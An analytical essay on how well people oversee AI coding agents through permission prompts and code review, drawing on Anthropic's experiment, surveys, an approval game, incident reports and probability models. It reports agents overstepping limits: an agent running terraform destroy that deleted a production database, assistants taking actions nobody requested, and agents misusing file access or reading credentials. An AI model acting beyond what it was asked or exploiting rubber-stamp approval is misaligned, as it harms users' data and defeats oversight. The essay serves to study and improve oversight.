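In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, compared with the 93% it reported in March. The company thinks the high rate means many users approve by reflex. Before the August figures appeared, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Code, Codex and Agentic Coding #7* that his impression was that many people were clicking yes mostly without thinking.

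But careful approvers would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 10 of them are bad:

| Approver | Bad requests rejected (of 10) | Good requests rejected (of 990) | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 10 | 0 | 99% |
| Catches everything but is overcautious | 10 | 20 | 97% |
| Never reads, and rejects 3 in 100 at random | 0.3 on average | 29.7 on average | 97% |
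| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The overcautious approver catches every bad request and the one who never reads catches 3% of them, yet both have the same approval rate. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's internal use in which an automated reviewer approved 713 of 720 requests, or 99%.

Vonk (2026), in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, argues that the 97% approval rate is meaningful only when compared with the 39% of plans that users reject. The comparison does show that users don't accept everything the agent proposes. But a plan leaves more room for disagreement than a command that runs the tests, so someone who read everything carefully could easily reject 39% of plans and 3% of commands.

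Users' settings are better evidence that many don't want to check each command. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. For 5% of users, the rule covered every command. Another 43% had rules that let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers practically equivalent to allowing every command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off altogether.

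People who switch off prompts know that they won't see the commands. They may trust the agent too much, or they may have good reason to trust it in a project where little can go wrong, but they haven't misjudged a particular command. Their rules also make the 97% approval rate a little more worrying. Commands that a rule lets through never produce a prompt, so the remaining prompts presumably include fewer of the most routine requests.

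### A dangerous command in 1,053 sessions

In an experiment by Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers stopped a dangerous command only 13.6% of the time. They did coding work in an environment that existed only for the study. Testers knew that the research firm was evaluating them, but not that it was studying how they answered permission prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

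Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, including all but six of the 143 that testers refused.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's users reject about 3% of all prompts in real work, so testers late in a session refused dangerous commands only slightly more often than users reject prompts in general. The comparison is rough because the people and tasks differed.

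The drop from 17% to 5% is consistent with approval fatigue, but it may overstate the effect. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. People who click quickly probably get through more prompts in a session, so the group with 50 or more prompts may have included more of them from the start. Fatigue during the session also can't explain why about 83% of testers approved the command early on. They may have brought the habit of approving commands from other work.

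*Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's data, attributes the decline to the limits of human vigilance. It cites Norman Mackworth's experiments of 1948 to 1950, in which people watched for rare signals and became much worse at detecting them within half an hour. The parallel is imperfect because Mackworth's observers only had to watch, while a developer who gets a permission prompt is usually trying to finish something else.

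The test environment makes the 13.6% hard to apply to ordinary work. Testers had no code or data of their own to lose, and some may have recognised the command as destructive and approved it because nothing there mattered. Developers seem to reason this way elsewhere. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% said they were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. On the other hand, people tend to be more careful than usual when they know they are being evaluated, and nobody can say which influence was stronger.

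The testers' expertise is also unclear. Anthropic describes them as "paid professional testers" in its article but as "paid developers" in a chart caption. If many of them rarely used a command line, some may not have known what the command would do.

Anthropic published the result to justify a product change, which is a reason to be cautious about it but not to dismiss it. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepted that constant confirmation requests don't make people safe and that the automated check is the better solution. But he pointed out that the check would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's wider security claims.

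Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model graded each session for harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. Harm at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. These users had something to lose, but they had chosen their own permission settings, so the two groups may have differed in their tasks and habits. Flagged sessions are also not typical of all sessions.

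### What developers say about their own habits

Wu and colleagues asked 203 developers how often they approve seven types of agent action without close review. The types included running destructive or privileged commands and changing production settings. For each type, between 21% and 36% of developers said they often did so, and 64% said so about at least one type.

Of the 105 developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all agent-written code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. This difference could easily be due to chance, so a manager can't assume that a developer who reviews code strictly also reads permission prompts.

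Inspecting diffs was an exception. Developers who inspected them were less likely to approve four types of action without close review, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. Alternatively, cautious people may both inspect diffs and review actions closely.

Developers who knew about the risks were not more cautious. Of those who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the 46 who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more freely. People who approve freely may also have caused or witnessed some of the incidents themselves.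 The 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems also approved six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers.

These answers describe habits, and not looking closely can be a sensible one. A developer who has seen an agent run the same harmless command fifty times learns little by studying it again. Some developers may also have shifted their attention from individual requests to the agent's output, which 57% said they watched, stepping in when needed. Watching the output helps when an agent is gradually going wrong, but it helps less when a single command does all the damage.

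Salerno and colleagues asked about permission prompts more directly in their survey. Of 107 practitioners, who could choose more than one answer, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which Salerno and colleagues think is probably an underestimate because people were reporting their own lapses. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests were so similar that "I stopped caring". Another said they had to deliver something within three hours, so they decided to read nothing, test it later and ship it if it worked.

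In the survey, 73% of respondents said they fully understood what their agents do, but 62.6% said they sometimes doubted whether agents were really doing what they claimed. At least 36% must have said both. Both answers can be true, because someone can know how agents work in general and still be unsure what one of them is doing now. But an approver needs to know what the agent is about to do, so general understanding is of limited use.

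In the 18 interviews that preceded the survey, almost half of the practitioners described their understanding as partial or said they had none. Talking about what they knew may have exposed gaps that a survey question did not, as writing an explanation does in experiments on the illusion of explanatory depth. However, the interviews and the survey involved different people and recorded answers differently, so the difference in results only hints at overconfidence. In a clearer example, one interviewee approved an action and the agent did something other than what he or she had expected.

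### An approval game and the effect of rarity

People catch dangerous commands far more often when they are looking for them. In *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, Wauters (2026) analysed more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. About 34% of the commands were threats, and players missed one in three of these threats.

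| Type of threat | Example | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious destruction | Deleting everything on the disk | 11.7% |
| Lasting changes to the system | Adding a hidden scheduled job | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running outside code | Installing a package with a deceptively similar name | 33.4% |
| Reaching beyond the task | Opening a file of cloud credentials | 35.0% |

Players missed about 12% of the obviously destructive commands, while Anthropic's testers missed 86% of commands that the company calls clearly dangerous. The two groups saw different commands, and the players were volunteers, many of whom probably found the game through a forum for programmers. Still, the difference is so large that ignorance is unlikely to be the main reason Anthropic's testers approved the commands. Many people can recognise such a command when that is their only task.

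Players' higher catch rate came with false alarms. They blocked a command that clears out old build files 45% of the time, and one that switches to a company's internal package server 59% of the time. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. A developer who rejected routine commands as often as the average player would soon find the agent useless.

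Signal detection theory helps to explain why people reject less when threats are rare. An approver should reject a request if the evidence against it is stronger than:

(share of good requests ÷ share of bad requests) × (cost of a needless rejection ÷ cost of a missed threat)

The strength of the evidence against a request is how many times more likely a bad request is to look that way than a good one. In the game, if both mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold for rejecting a request is 66 ÷ 34, or about 2, so mild suspicion is enough to reject it. If only one request in 1,000 is bad, the threshold rises to 999, and an approver should let most suspicious-looking requests through. But if missing a threat also does 1,000 times as much harm as a needless rejection, the threshold falls to about 1. When bad requests are rare, it therefore makes sense to approve a somewhat suspicious one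 if the possible damage is small, but not if the command could wipe a production database.

An obviously destructive command is by itself very strong evidence of a bad request, because good requests almost never look like that. Someone who reads and understands it should reject it even if threats are very rare. Rarity probably matters earlier, because people who almost never see a bad request learn that reading is a waste of time. If one request in 1,000 is bad and each takes ten seconds to read, an approver reads for almost three hours per bad request, and in nearly every case the result would have been the same without reading.

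In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 63.6% of respondents said they check a request more carefully when it is unexpected, and 76.6% when it involves writing, deleting or gaining extra privileges. This is a reasonable way to save effort, but it works only if the person notices at first glance that the request is unusual. Someone who expects another harmless command and recognises only the prompt's familiar format may not notice.

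The game can't show how much of the difference is due to rarity. Players also knew that there were threats, had no coding task to distract them and scored points for catching them. Time pressure should have made them worse, and they did miss more threats towards the end of a play, though Wauters thinks they may have been rushing to fit in a few more commands. A proper test would give the same commands to people doing the same work and vary only how many were threats.

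People may approve requests that overreach even when such requests are common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who did not work in software supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve or reject every action approved those seven actions 40% of the time. Thirty of them let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, and seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Some may have liked the extra help, so not every approval was necessarily a mistake.

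Yan also asked people how much in control they felt. Those who approved actions one by one blocked about 60% of the actions that went too far, while another group, who had first written standing rules for the assistant, blocked only about 40%. Both groups reported a high sense of control, with no reliable difference between them, so in this experiment people's sense of control was a poor guide to how many of these actions they had blocked.

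### How closely reviewers read finished code

Reviewers of finished code have more time than people answering prompts, and most claim to be careful with AI-written code. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) compared such claims with reviewers' eye movements. They recruited 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations to review four Python files, averaging 77 lines each. All the code came from open-source projects and predated ChatGPT, but some passages were labelled as written by an AI tool. The researchers varied which files had labels, so that some people saw a passage with a label and others saw the same passage without one.

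An eye tracker recorded how long reviewers' eyes rested on each passage and how far they jumped between resting points. Short jumps suggest line-by-line reading, and long ones suggest skimming. Reviewers looked at code longer when it had a label. They spent about 5 seconds more than the usual 15 on one six-line passage, and about 15 seconds (60%) more on a 25-line passage. The length of the jumps did not change.

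Khojah and colleagues conclude that reviewers spent more time on the labelled code but did not examine it more thoroughly, although many said they had. This conclusion assumes that jump length is the right measure of thoroughness. A reviewer who goes over a passage twice at the same pace has arguably examined it more closely, and an earlier study cited in the paper found that people who looked longer at faulty code also found more faults. The labelled passages were also highlighted on the screen, which may have drawn people's eyes whoever had supposedly written the code. The researchers planted faults in the files but did not count how many each reviewer found, so the experiment can't show whether the extra time helped.

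In interviews afterwards, 20 reviewers said they had judged all the code in the same way. The other 12 looked for different things in code labelled as AI-written, depending on how much they trusted AI. Those with more trust expected the logic to be sound and checked the style, while those with less trust checked the logic. One test manager trusted AI-written code more than people's code and paid little attention to the labelled passages unless there was time to spare. If an agent's code is tidy but its logic is wrong, reviewers who trust AI may miss the error because they are checking the style.

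Records from open-source projects show what developers do outside the laboratory, but only when their actions leave a trace. In *On Autopilot?*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) compared pull requests that people wrote alone, those that people wrote with an agent's help, and those that agents opened themselves. They counted how many received no comment or review from any person other than the one who opened them. The shares and average times below combine their figures for contributors with different amounts of code in the project.

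| Who wrote the pull request | Share merged | Merged without outside feedback from a person | Average time to merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 83% | 20% | 3.1 days |
| A person with an agent | 81% | 79% | 0.4 days |
| An agent | 55% | 2% | 2.4 days |

Projects merged work that people did with an agent quickly, usually without written feedback from anyone else. The pattern was strongest for contributors with no earlier code in the project. Projects merged these newcomers' AI-assisted work after about four hours on average, and 87% of it had no outside feedback. When such newcomers worked without AI, merging took 3.7 days on average, and only 23% of their work went in without feedback.

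People may have read the code even where no comments were counted. The person who worked with the agent may have checked it thoroughly, but the count leaves out that person's comments. A maintainer can also read a change and merge it without writing anything. Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues did not analyse the reasons, but they suspect that people gave agents the easiest tasks. Projects also do not approve AI-written code automatically, since people commented on nearly all the pull requests that agents opened and turned down almost half of them (bottom row of the table).

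Other records are also inconsistent. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compares pull requests within the same projects. People took part in 42% of the reviews of agents' work and 47% of the reviews of people's work, and automated reviewers did the rest alone. About a quarter of the human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, so counting comments overstates how much people assessed the code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. The extra rounds could mean that people examined the code more closely or that it needed more correction.

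Some evidence also suggests that reviewers relax with experience. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* cites a 2026 study of more than 11,000 reviews of agents' code, in which approval rates rose by 14.5 percentage points over time and comments on individual lines fell by 22%. Reviewers may have grown careless, or the agents may have improved and given them less to object to. Distinguishing between these explanations would require checking the quality of the code.

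### Inattention and overconfidence in this evidence

None of these studies measures overconfidence directly, because none recorded both how sure people were of individual approvals and whether those approvals were right.

| Evidence | Attention | Accuracy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's experiment | Number of earlier prompts only | One command per person | Not reported |
| Wu and colleagues | Developers' own accounts | Not tested | Not asked about single approvals |
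| Salerno and colleagues | Practitioners' own accounts | Not tested | Understanding of agents in general |
| Approval game | Not measured | About ten decisions per play | Not asked |
| Yan | Time spent on decisions | 18 actions per person | Sense of control overall |
| Khojah and colleagues | Eye movements | Not scored | Trust in AI, from interviews |
| Pull-request records | Comments and times | Not tested | Not recorded |

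The evidence that people are inattentive at permission prompts is fairly strong. Many developers admit to skimming or approving by default, testers refused less often after many prompts, and players who were looking for obviously destructive commands caught most of them. The evidence is weaker for finished code, because people can read a change without leaving a comment and review records conflict.

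Some of the evidence concerns people who know they haven't understood or checked a change, such as the developer with three hours left. Pressure seems to be one reason they approve changes anyway. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who found it more demanding to handle approval requests, or to monitor agents while doing other work, were slightly more likely to say they sometimes approve code they don't fully understand.

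The evidence for overconfidence is mostly indirect. Players who were looking for threats let through a third of the attempts to reach beyond the task. This makes inattention a less convincing explanation, but some of those players may have been guessing rather than confident. Yan's participants felt in control while approving much that nobody had asked for, but a general feeling of control doesn't show that they were confident in any particular decision. The most direct evidence is probably the interviewee who approved an action and got a different one, though this is a single recollection.

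Overconfidence could still explain some of the inattention, since a developer who is sure that an agent's commands are harmless has little reason to read them. People may also overestimate how attentive they are. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, but only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully. If people do overestimate their attention, surveys will overstate how carefully they approve requests, and approvers may see no need to change how they work. Anthropic's experiment could have tested this by asking testers beforehand how likely they were to refuse a dangerous command, and comparing their answers with the 13.6% who refused.

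## Commands and configuration changes whose effects the text does not show

Even someone who reads every prompt carefully may be unable to tell what a command will do, because its effect can depend on the programs it starts, settings in other files and the state of the system when it runs.

Zhong, Liao and colleagues give the example of a prompt for `python3 setup.py` in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026). It looks routine, but it tells the computer to run whatever the file `setup.py` contains. Suppose the file includes these lines:

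```
settings = json.load(open("settings.json"))
cache = Path.home() / settings.get("cache_dir", "")
shutil.rmtree(cache)
```

The first line reads a settings file. The second looks up the name of a folder for temporary files inside the user's home directory, and the third deletes that folder. If the settings file names the folder `.shop-cache`, the script deletes temporary files. If the entry is missing, the script uses an empty name, so the path leads to the home directory itself and the script deletes everything in it. The prompt looks the same in both cases. An approver who opened the script could spot the danger, but would also have to open the settings file to know whether it applies.

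Often there is far more to read than three lines. `cargo build`, the usual command for compiling a Rust program, can also run scripts from other people's packages that the program uses. Zhong and colleagues describe how a malicious package could use such a script to read a developer's key for logging in to other machines.

Long commands can be just as hard to judge. In one example, OpenAI's coding agent Codex asked to run a dense shell script that only replaced one word in one file. The prompt also included an option to stop asking about `sed -i`, a command that can edit any file the user is able to change. A person who worked through the script and found it harmless could still have permitted much more than that one edit by choosing this option.

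Automatic filters have the same difficulty when they judge a command by its text. A filter that blocks the usual delete command, `rm`, won't stop an agent from deleting a file with a line of Python.

### A study of 290 reports

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. Most (205) came from GitHub issues, which are public bug reports. The rest came from social media (31), product forums (25), blog posts (18) and the National Vulnerability Database, a public list of security flaws (11). They excluded duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action. In 158 reports the harm had happened, 49 demonstrated a possible attack, and 83 described a weakness that nobody had shown to cause harm. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and then reviewed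 its labels.

User review was a factor in 105 reports. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt did not show the user enough about what the command would do. Six involved both.

The 80 reports of automatic approval mostly concern inattention or a risk that users took knowingly. Overconfidence is more likely among the 31, because a short, familiar command can seem to need no further thought. But some of those users may have approved a complicated command knowing they couldn't follow it, and the labels don't distinguish them from overconfident users.

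The study can't show how often approval fails, because the 290 reports came from an unknown number of agent sessions. People write about a wiped drive but not about the prompts they answered without trouble. Similarly, automatic approval may account for 80 reports and answered prompts for 31 because automatic approval is more common, not because it is more dangerous. Harm that is hard to notice is probably underrepresented too. In the reports that recorded whether the affected user noticed the harm, 10% of users noticed it only later and 8% never did. Most of the cases that users never noticed involved stolen passwords or keys, and security researchers reported them.

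The reports are better evidence of how serious such mistakes can be. Of those that recorded whether users got their files back, 40% described a permanent loss of some or all of the files. Users reversed some of the other losses with a single command.

### A permissions change at Cloudflare

People can cause the same kind of failure without any AI. Cloudflare carries and protects traffic for other companies' websites. On 18 November 2025, sites around the world stopped loading after its staff changed the permissions on one of its databases. The company called it its worst outage since 2019 (Cloudflare, 2025).

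1. At 11:05 UTC, staff changed the database so that users could see descriptions of some underlying tables. The users already had access to these tables, and the change was part of a plan to make the system more secure and reliable.
2. Every few minutes, an existing query produced a list of "features", the traits that Cloudflare's software uses to judge whether a visitor is a person or a bot. The query asked for the columns of a table by name but did not say which database the table was in. Before the change it found one set of columns. Afterwards it also found the columns of the underlying tables.
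3. The list normally had about 60 features. With the duplicates it had more than 200, the most that the software running on Cloudflare's network could accept.
4. The newer version of that software crashed when the list went over the limit, and visitors saw error pages. The older version kept running but gave every visitor the score of a bot, so sites that block bots turned away real people.

Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and all systems were back to normal at 17:06. Staff lost time because they first suspected an attack. They were updating the database gradually, and only the updated parts produced a bad list, so the network kept failing and recovering as good and bad lists alternated. Gradual updates usually limit the damage from a mistake, but here the damage spread through a file that went to the whole network within minutes, and the gradual update made the cause harder to find.

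To foresee the outage, an approver would have had to know that a query in another system left out the database name, that its output fed a file with a limit of 200, and that the software would crash above the limit. None of this was visible in the permissions change, so someone could have understood the change perfectly, agreed with its purpose and approved it without foreseeing the outage. Cloudflare does not say who reviewed the change or how sure they were, so the outage is an example of hidden effects but not evidence that anyone was overconfident. The follow-up steps it lists include checking internally generated files as strictly as files from customers and adding more switches that can turn a feature off everywhere, but none of them would make approval stricter.

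A change that is usually safe can also cause harm under certain conditions. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traces an email outage on 12 November 2026 to a hidden Windows defect that caused trouble only when planned maintenance coincided with a shift of traffic from another service and peak hours in North America. Without the defect, the servers could have handled all three at once. An approver who looked only at the maintenance plan would have had little reason to object.

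### A database that an agent deleted

Alexey Grigorev, who runs free online courses in data engineering, lost his course platform in February 2026 after he let a coding agent run a command he thought he understood. His account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, describes in unusual detail what he believed at each step.

Grigorev was using Claude Code with Terraform, a program that creates and removes servers, databases and other cloud resources. Terraform records the resources it manages in a state file, and the command `terraform destroy` deletes every resource listed there. He had changed laptops and left the state file on the old one. Without a record of the existing resources, Terraform began to create everything again. He stopped it, and the agent started removing the duplicates one at a time.

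Meanwhile Grigorev copied the old state file to the new laptop, and the agent unpacked it into the working folder without his noticing. The state file in use now listed the live course platform. The agent said that `terraform destroy` would be a cleaner way to remove the duplicates, which seemed logical to him, so he let it go ahead. The command deleted the platform's database, which held two and a half years of students' work, along with its automatic backups. Amazon, which hosted the database, found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it a day later.

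With the state file from earlier that evening, the same command would probably have removed only the duplicates. Grigorev teaches Terraform and knew what `terraform destroy` does in general. He was wrong only about which state file was in the folder, and the command didn't show that.

Grigorev approved this only in a loose sense. He says in an interview for Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* that he had switched permission prompts off, so he never clicked to approve anything. But he saw what the agent was about to do, thought about it and chose not to stop it. He had been confident that the clean-up would not affect the live platform, and he says he is still overconfident in his Terraform skills. That makes this a clearer case of overconfidence than most, although he was judging himself after he knew how badly it had gone. He also believes he would not have made the mistake by hand,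 because he would have unpacked the file himself and known what would follow. Spinellis similarly argues that writing code forces people to learn things a reviewer can skip.

The causes of other recent outages are less clear. Amazon rejects a report that its coding agent caused a cloud outage in December 2025 and, according to The Decoder, blames misconfigured access controls. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a US senator's office linked outages at banks and the National Security Agency to botched patches for flaws that AI had found. The head of one AI company told Forlini that people who approve such patches see a recommendation but not the systems it affects. He may be right, but he was commenting as an outsider, and nobody has established what the approvers saw. A security specialist in the same article said that teams don't always have time to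 test every update. If so, some teams knew they were taking a risk.

### What previews show and leave out

Some programs offer a dry run, which lists what they would do without doing it. Terraform's version, called a plan, compares the written description of the system with the state file and the existing resources, then lists what Terraform would create, change or delete. Gruntwork, which sells infrastructure tools, recommends attaching this list to the pull request so that reviewers see it before anything runs.

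Grigorev got his first warning from a plan. He told Rootly that he expected five or six new resources and saw about a hundred, so he stopped the agent, which had already started creating them. The project did not need that many. The plan listed them because the state file was missing, and the count was far enough from what he expected to expose the mistake. When he let `terraform destroy` run, he had no such list in front of him to show that the live database would be deleted.

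A preview helps most when the approver knows roughly what should be in it. It also covers only the direct effects that the tool can work out, as the examples so far illustrate:

| Change | What a preview could show | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Retry limit from 3 to 10 | The new value, and perhaps which services read it | Up to 1,331 attempts on a failing database |
| Cloudflare's permissions | Which users could see which tables | The duplicates in another system's query, and the crash |
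| `terraform destroy` | Every resource in the current state file | Resources that are not in the state file |
| `python3 setup.py`, with its changes on hold | Files that the script changed or deleted | Data that the script had already sent elsewhere |

A preview can also go out of date if the system changes before the command runs. Terraform partly addresses this by letting people save a plan and later apply exactly that plan. It does not apply the plan if the state file has changed in the meantime.

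Many commands, including most scripts, have no dry run. YoloFS, a file system built by Zhong and colleagues, lets the agent run a command but keeps its file changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. The user sees which files the command added, changed, deleted or renamed, and can discard all the changes. Because the user sees what the command did, they don't have to rely on a prediction. Discarding changes can't undo the reading of a password, so YoloFS asks for permission before it lets a command read sensitive files.

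Agents that could see this information noticed and undid the damage in 8 of 11 test tasks with hidden harmful effects. In the other 3, the changes looked to the agent like part of the job, so a person would have had to catch them in the final review. YoloFS covers only files, so if a command changes a remote database or restarts a service, the effects happen immediately.

An accurate preview might make an approver too confident. After checking every direct effect it lists, the approver may feel they have checked all the effects, much as people who understand one level of a mechanism tend to think they understand the rest. No experiment seems to have tested this with infrastructure plans.

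### Approval by outside boards

Long before coding agents, many companies sent changes to a change advisory board, a group of managers and specialists from outside the team that made the change. *Streamlining change approval*, from the research programme DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), describes a 2019 study of this kind of approval. The study found no evidence that more formal outside review was associated with a smaller share of changes causing failures in live use. Teams required to get such review also delivered software more slowly. DORA suggests that people so far from a change may not understand its implications, and recommends review by colleagues together with automated checks.

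Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* reports that *Accelerate* (2018), an earlier book from the same line of research, likewise found no correlation between outside approval and the change fail rate. A later Forrester survey, reported in *The New Change Management*, found that companies that sent every change to a board had neither better availability nor fewer failed changes. But it also found that effective change management in general was associated with much better availability, so the result is evidence against sending every change to a board, not against controls in general.

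These are correlations between organisations. DORA notes that companies often add approvals after stability problems, which could hide a benefit of the approvals. If the companies that set up boards have the most fragile systems, a board could prevent some failures and still leave its company with as many as other companies have.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority found that boards approved more than 90% of the major changes it examined from 2019, and that at some firms the board had not rejected a single one, according to HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021). The regulator questioned how effective such boards were. But as with permission prompts, a high approval rate alone proves little. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports from the same review that 3.8% of major changes led to an incident, so a board that made no mistakes might also have approved more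 than 90%. Teams may also fix or withdraw their weakest changes beforehand because they know a board will look at them. The 3.8% is more informative, because those changes caused incidents despite whatever approval they had gone through.

All this research concerns changes that people made, usually with a colleague nearby who knew the code. DORA's advice to move approval closer to the work assumes such a colleague exists. When an agent has written the change, the person closest to the work may be the developer who asked for it, who may not know the affected systems much better than an approval board would.

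## How much safety an approval step adds

The protection an approval step gives depends on how many proposals are bad and how many of those the approver rejects. Suppose 20% of an agent's proposals are wrong and the approver does as well as the programmers who judged AI-written assertions, who caught 49% of the faulty ones and rejected 26% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 proposals:

| | Rejected | Accepted |
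|---|---|---|
| 200 bad proposals | 98 | 102 |
| 800 good proposals | 208 | 592 |

Of the 694 accepted proposals, 102 are still wrong, or about 15%. With b for the base rate, c for the catch rate and f for the false alarm rate, the general formula is:

share of accepted proposals that are bad = b(1 − c) ÷ [b(1 − c) + (1 − b)(1 − f)]

The approver cut the number of bad changes reaching the live system by almost half, from 200 to 102. But the share of bad changes among those approved was still 15%, down from 20% of all proposals, because the approver also rejected 208 good ones. The 15% is the relevant figure for deciding how far to trust a change because a colleague approved it. About two out of three rejections in this example are mistakes, so colleagues may come to take the approver's objections less seriously.

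Dangerous commands are presumably much rarer than faulty code. Suppose 1 command in 1,000 is dangerous and approvers catch 13.6% of the dangerous ones, as Anthropic's testers did. Over 1,000 commands, the chance that at least one dangerous command runs is then 58%, compared with 63% if nobody checks. An automated check that catches 89% would lower the chance to about 10%.

At those rates, approvers answer about 7,350 prompts for every dangerous command they stop (1 ÷ (0.001 × 0.136)). If each prompt takes ten seconds, that comes to about 20 hours. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the damage the command would have done.

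A catch rate also counts all bad proposals equally. Suppose that of ten bad changes, nine would each take an hour to repair and one would take 100 hours. An approver who catches only the nine small ones has a catch rate of 90% but prevents only 9 of the 109 hours of repair work, or about 8%. If approvers are better at spotting destructive commands than minor errors, the share of harm they prevent is higher than their catch rate. It is lower if the worst damage comes from changes that look harmless, such as a new retry limit.

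### What overconfidence adds to plain error

An approver who misses an error may still feel uneasy enough to look again, or to ask someone else to. An overconfident approver is less likely to do so. A simple model shows how much this could matter:

total catch rate = c1 + (1 − c1) × q × c2

Here c1 is the share of bad proposals the approver catches at first, q is the chance that a missed error raises doubt and prompts a second look, and c2 is the share of those errors the approver catches on the second look. The table uses the measured 49% for c1. The values of q and the 0.8 for c2 are illustrative.

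| Chance that a missed error leads to a second look (q) | Total catch rate | Bad proposals accepted, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 102 |
| 0.2 | 57% | 86 |
| 0.6 | 73% | 53 |
| 1 | 90% | 20 |

An approver with a q of 0.2 accepts 33 more bad proposals than one with a q of 0.6, although both are equally good at spotting errors on a first reading. If overconfidence causes the lower q, it adds those 33 to the bad proposals accepted through plain error.

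q can also be low because approvers don't act on their doubts. Someone who has doubts about 60% of their missed errors but has time to follow up on only a third of those doubts also has a q of 0.2. Half of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they sometimes approve agents' code without fully understanding it, so failing to act on doubts may be common. Inattention matters at an earlier stage, because a person who doesn't read a proposal catches almost no errors at first.

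Second looks take time, so it also matters whether they go to the right proposals. Take the 694 accepted proposals from the example, 102 of them bad, and keep c2 at 0.8:

| What the approver doubts | Second looks | Second looks at bad proposals | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of all accepted proposals | 139 | 20 | 16 |
| 60% of the bad ones and 13% of the good ones | 138 | 61 | 49 |
| 60% of all accepted proposals | 416 | 61 | 49 |

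If an approver is as sure of wrong verdicts as of right ones, as the programmers who judged assertions roughly were, using confidence to choose which proposals to recheck works no better than choosing at random. Lower confidence across the board would still help because it leads to more checking, but this approver needs 416 second looks to catch the errors that someone whose confidence better separates right verdicts from wrong ones catches in 138.

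A c2 of 0.8 is probably too high when the same person reviews the change again. An approver who believes that only one service reads the settings file will get 176 attempts instead of 1,331 every time they redo the sum. A colleague may not share that belief, but the errors left after one review are likely to be harder than average for anyone to catch.

### When two checks miss the same commands

In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check missed 11.0% of the dangerous commands and people missed 86.4%. If people are just as likely to stop a dangerous command that the automated check misses as any other, the two checks together should miss 9.5% (11.0% × 86.4%) and stop 90.5%.

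Anthropic's counts make it possible to test that assumption:

| | People refused | People approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated check let through | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

People refused 15% of the commands that the automated check blocked, but only 5% of the 116 it let through. Adding people's refusals therefore raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. If people and the check had failed independently, people would have stopped about 16 of those 116 commands instead of 6.

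A difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p ≈ 0.005) if each tester's command were a separate case. But Anthropic does not report how many different commands it used, so a few that fooled both people and software could account for much of the difference. With only 116 commands, the true rate behind the 5% could also be from about 2% to 11%. Even at 11%, people would have raised the total by only about one percentage point.

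Some dangerous commands may be hard for both people and software to detect. If so, the 13.6% catch rate overstates how much a person adds after an automated check, because it includes commands that the check would have stopped anyway.

The calculation also assumes that a person and the automated check can each stop a command alone. In practice, when Anthropic's check blocks an action, Claude sometimes asks the user for permission to go ahead. If the testers could have overruled every block, and had answered as they did in the experiment, only the 137 commands (13%) that both they and the check rejected would have been stopped. People who know that the check has blocked a command would presumably be more careful, but the experiment did not test this.

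Anthropic limits this risk for some actions. For example, its check never approves sending code or passwords to outside destinations, even if the user asks. To send them, the user has to switch the check off or run the command by hand.

### Replacing routine approval

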